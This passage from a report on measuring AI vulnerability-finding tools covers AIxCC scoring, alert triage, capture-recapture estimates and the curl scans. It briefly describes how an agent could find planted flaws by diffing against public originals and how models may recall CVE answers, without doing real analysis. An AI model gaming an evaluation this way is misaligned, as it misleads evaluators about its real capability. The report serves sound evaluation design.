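The accuracy multiplier decided second place. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that Theori lost 16.3 points to it and finished with 210.7, while Trail of Bits lost 0.6 and finished with 219.4. Without these penalties, Theori would have led by 227.0 to 220.0. About 32% of Theori's patches were accurate, compared with 79% for Trail of Bits. Second place won $3 million and third place won $1.5 million.

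Teams adapted to the scoring rules. All seven submitted crashing inputs as soon as they had removed obvious duplicates, because speed earned points and a remaining duplicate carried no accuracy penalty. They were more careful with patches. Three systems could write a patch for a suspected flaw without first triggering it, but they held such patches back, and one system did so until 30 minutes before the deadline.

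The final rules on duplicates came late. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls adding two components to deal with them shortly before the deadline. These components tested each patch against the crashes from other suspected bugs. If two patches each fixed the other's crash, the system sent only one. lkmidas calls this gamesmanship, but maintainers would also benefit from receiving one patch instead of two.

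The contest scores are a poor measure of which system was best at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points largely because its system ran for the whole contest, while its two closest rivals' systems stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same challenges in a laboratory, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

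### Judging alerts that may be false

The contest also tested triage. During a challenge, the organisers could send the systems an alert in the format static analyzers use, naming a type of flaw and a place in the code. Some alerts were false. Each system could answer "correct" or "incorrect" with a written reason, and a right answer earned up to 1 point. A wrong answer, or one the system later replaced, counted against the system's accuracy.

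Eight of the 13 alerts were valid. Some teams relied on matching an alert to a crash their own system had already found. This could confirm that an alert was valid but couldn't show that one was false, so a system that used only this method had to leave false alerts unanswered.

| Team | Alerts answered | Right answers | Accuracy on answered alerts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
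| Fuzzing Brain | 7 | 7 | 100% | 6.2 |
| Team Atlanta | 8 | 6 | 75% | 6.0 |
| Shellphish | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8.5 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 13 | 10 | 77% | 9.7 |

Trail of Bits had perfect accuracy but judged only one of the 13 alerts, which would be little help to a maintainer who had to sort them all. Evaluators should therefore report unanswered items separately. The differences between teams are also weak evidence of skill because there were so few alerts, and a system that always answered "correct" would have been right about eight of them.

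### Counting what the contest found

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, perhaps after further analysis or by separating duplicates differently.

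DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. The systems had identified 54 in either case, so the correction alone raised recall from 77% to 86%. DARPA also states that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but the 43 they patched are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 identified.

The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems, each with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of AI model credits. A single system would have lower recall, and recall for real flaws is unknown.

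### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

An evaluator who plants flaws in a program knows how many of them a tool should find. Suppose the tool finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and also finds 20 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the program had about 25 real flaws and the tool missed about five. If the tool finds real flaws only half as often, the program had about 50 and the tool missed about 30.

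Planted flaws can be unrealistically easy to find. For his post *AIxCC curl details*, Stenberg looked into how the organisers of DARPA's final had added flaws to curl. Zhang and colleagues list one of curl's six planted flaws among several backdoors that the organisers had labelled with a "flag" string. An auditor could recognise such a label without understanding the code.

An agent with internet access could also compare the altered program with the public original. DARPA restricted the systems' internet access and banned such comparisons. Similar tests need the same restrictions, or the agent may find every planted flaw without looking for vulnerabilities.

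Another method is to run the tool on an old version of a program and check its findings against flaws published since. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes such a test on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. The researchers began with nine known flaws but decided that these were too few to tell a tool with 40% recall from one with 55%, because the first would find about four and the second about five. They expanded the test to 64 flaws, where the expected difference is about ten.

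The old version and the model's training should both predate the flaws' publication. A model trained after an advisory came out may reproduce the answer from its training data. The Claude models' references to CVEs in Rajan's test suggest that this happens. The training requirement limits the method's use on the newest models, because few flaws will have been published since their training ended.

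### Using the overlap between two searches

Evaluators can estimate how many flaws two audits both missed by using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose two teams audit the same program independently. After triage, team A has 30 real flaws, team B has 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Team A found 12 of team B's 20 flaws, which suggests that A's recall is about 60%. If its 30 flaws are 60% of the total, the program contains about 50. In general,

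estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / (flaws found by both)

Together the teams found 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 10 shared flaws, the estimated total would be 60, and with 15 it would be 40.

The method assumes that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. This assumption usually fails because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws, which each search has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each search will find about 45 flaws, and about 32 or 33 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 62 instead of 100, so each search appears to have 72% recall when its true recall is 45%.

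Using the same AI model for both searches makes the problem worse, since it may miss the same flaws each time. Two tools that look for different things cause the opposite error. If a fuzzer looks for memory faults and an agent looks for access-control errors, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. The method works best when the searches use different tools and people but cover the same types of flaw. When both searches tend to miss the same flaws, the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

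### What later searches found in curl

In May 2026 the Mythos scan of curl produced one finding that the maintainers accepted as a vulnerability. According to the *curl security review log* (2026), which Stenberg posted under his username bagder, the scan began on 6 May and covered the code in curl's two main source folders.

The last release before the scan was version 8.20.0, from 29 April. Each curl advisory lists the first and last affected versions, so one can check whether a flaw was already in that release. For example, curl (2026) disclosed a cookie flaw in September that affects versions 7.46.0 to 8.21.0. In October, curl disclosed a data leak that was introduced in version 7.86.0 and was still in 8.22.0. Both ranges include 8.20.0.

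curl's vulnerability table does this for every release, and it now lists 46 published flaws that affect 8.20.0. An older version of the page, which curl published after the June release, listed 18.

| Advisories counted up to | Known flaws in 8.20.0 | Share that the Mythos scan reported |
|---|---|---|
| The June release | 18 | 1 in 18 (6%) |
| The October release | 46 | 1 in 46 (2%) |

The calculation assumes that the 46 include the flaw Mythos found, which leaves up to 45 that the scan missed. According to the scan's report, which Stenberg quotes, the scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the first 18 advisories included at least three. In two, curl used memory after releasing it, and in a third it released the same memory twice.

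The match isn't exact, because the scan examined the code as it stood a week after the release, when developers may already have fixed or changed something, and because some of the 46 flaws may lie outside the two folders. If any of the ordinary bugs in the Mythos report later received an advisory, the scan found the flaw but misclassified it.

The 46 flaws are still a lower bound on the number in the release, because people keep finding more. The table lists none for version 8.23.0, released in October, although the maintainers accepted five of the 45 claims that Stenberg received from Anthropic's scanner in November. The table apparently did not yet include those five. Some defects will never appear in it because of curl's higher bar for Low flaws.

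These figures compare one scan with months of work by many researchers using many tools, so they don't show that Mythos was worse than other tools. A fair comparison would run each tool on the same version with the same budget and count how many of the 46 each one found.

### What an evaluation should report

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that the methods used to assess the agents often can't be compared. Five pieces of information would let readers compare most results and apply their own costs.

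| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Base rate | The numbers of vulnerable and harmless items, or for a real program its size and the number of known flaws |
| Judge | Who or what decided whether each finding was real, and whether they were independent of the tool's maker |
| Error definitions | How the evaluation counts duplicates, ordinary bugs, unanswered items and undecided findings |
| Checking hours per confirmed flaw | All the time people spent on findings, including false ones, divided by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities |
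| Results by severity and flaw type | Flaws found, flaws missed and false alarms in each group |

Evaluation results depend on who or what judges the patches, even when a program can test them by running the code. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the flaws from DARPA's final and asked for patches. Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check were wrong (38%), as were 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others broke features that the tests didn't cover.

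Precision doesn't account for how long each finding takes to check. Suppose half of one tool's findings are real but each finding takes four hours to check, while only a fifth of another's are real but each comes with a good reproducer and takes half an hour. The first tool takes eight hours of checking per confirmed flaw, and the second takes two and a half. Few evaluators measure this time, though some could estimate it from records they already have. Zhang and colleagues report that reviewing the patches took two person-weeks, which at 40 hours a week is about an hour and a quarter for each of the 64 correct patches.

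Overall recall can hide the failures that matter most. If a program has 90 minor flaws and 10 serious ones, a tool that finds all the minor flaws and none of the serious ones has 90% recall. An overall figure can also hide differences between flaw types, as with the filter that dismissed almost no injection flaws but 85% of weak hashing flaws.

Splitting the results leaves fewer flaws in each group, so evaluators should publish counts as well as percentages. If a test includes only ten serious flaws and the tool finds nine, its true recall for such flaws could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%.
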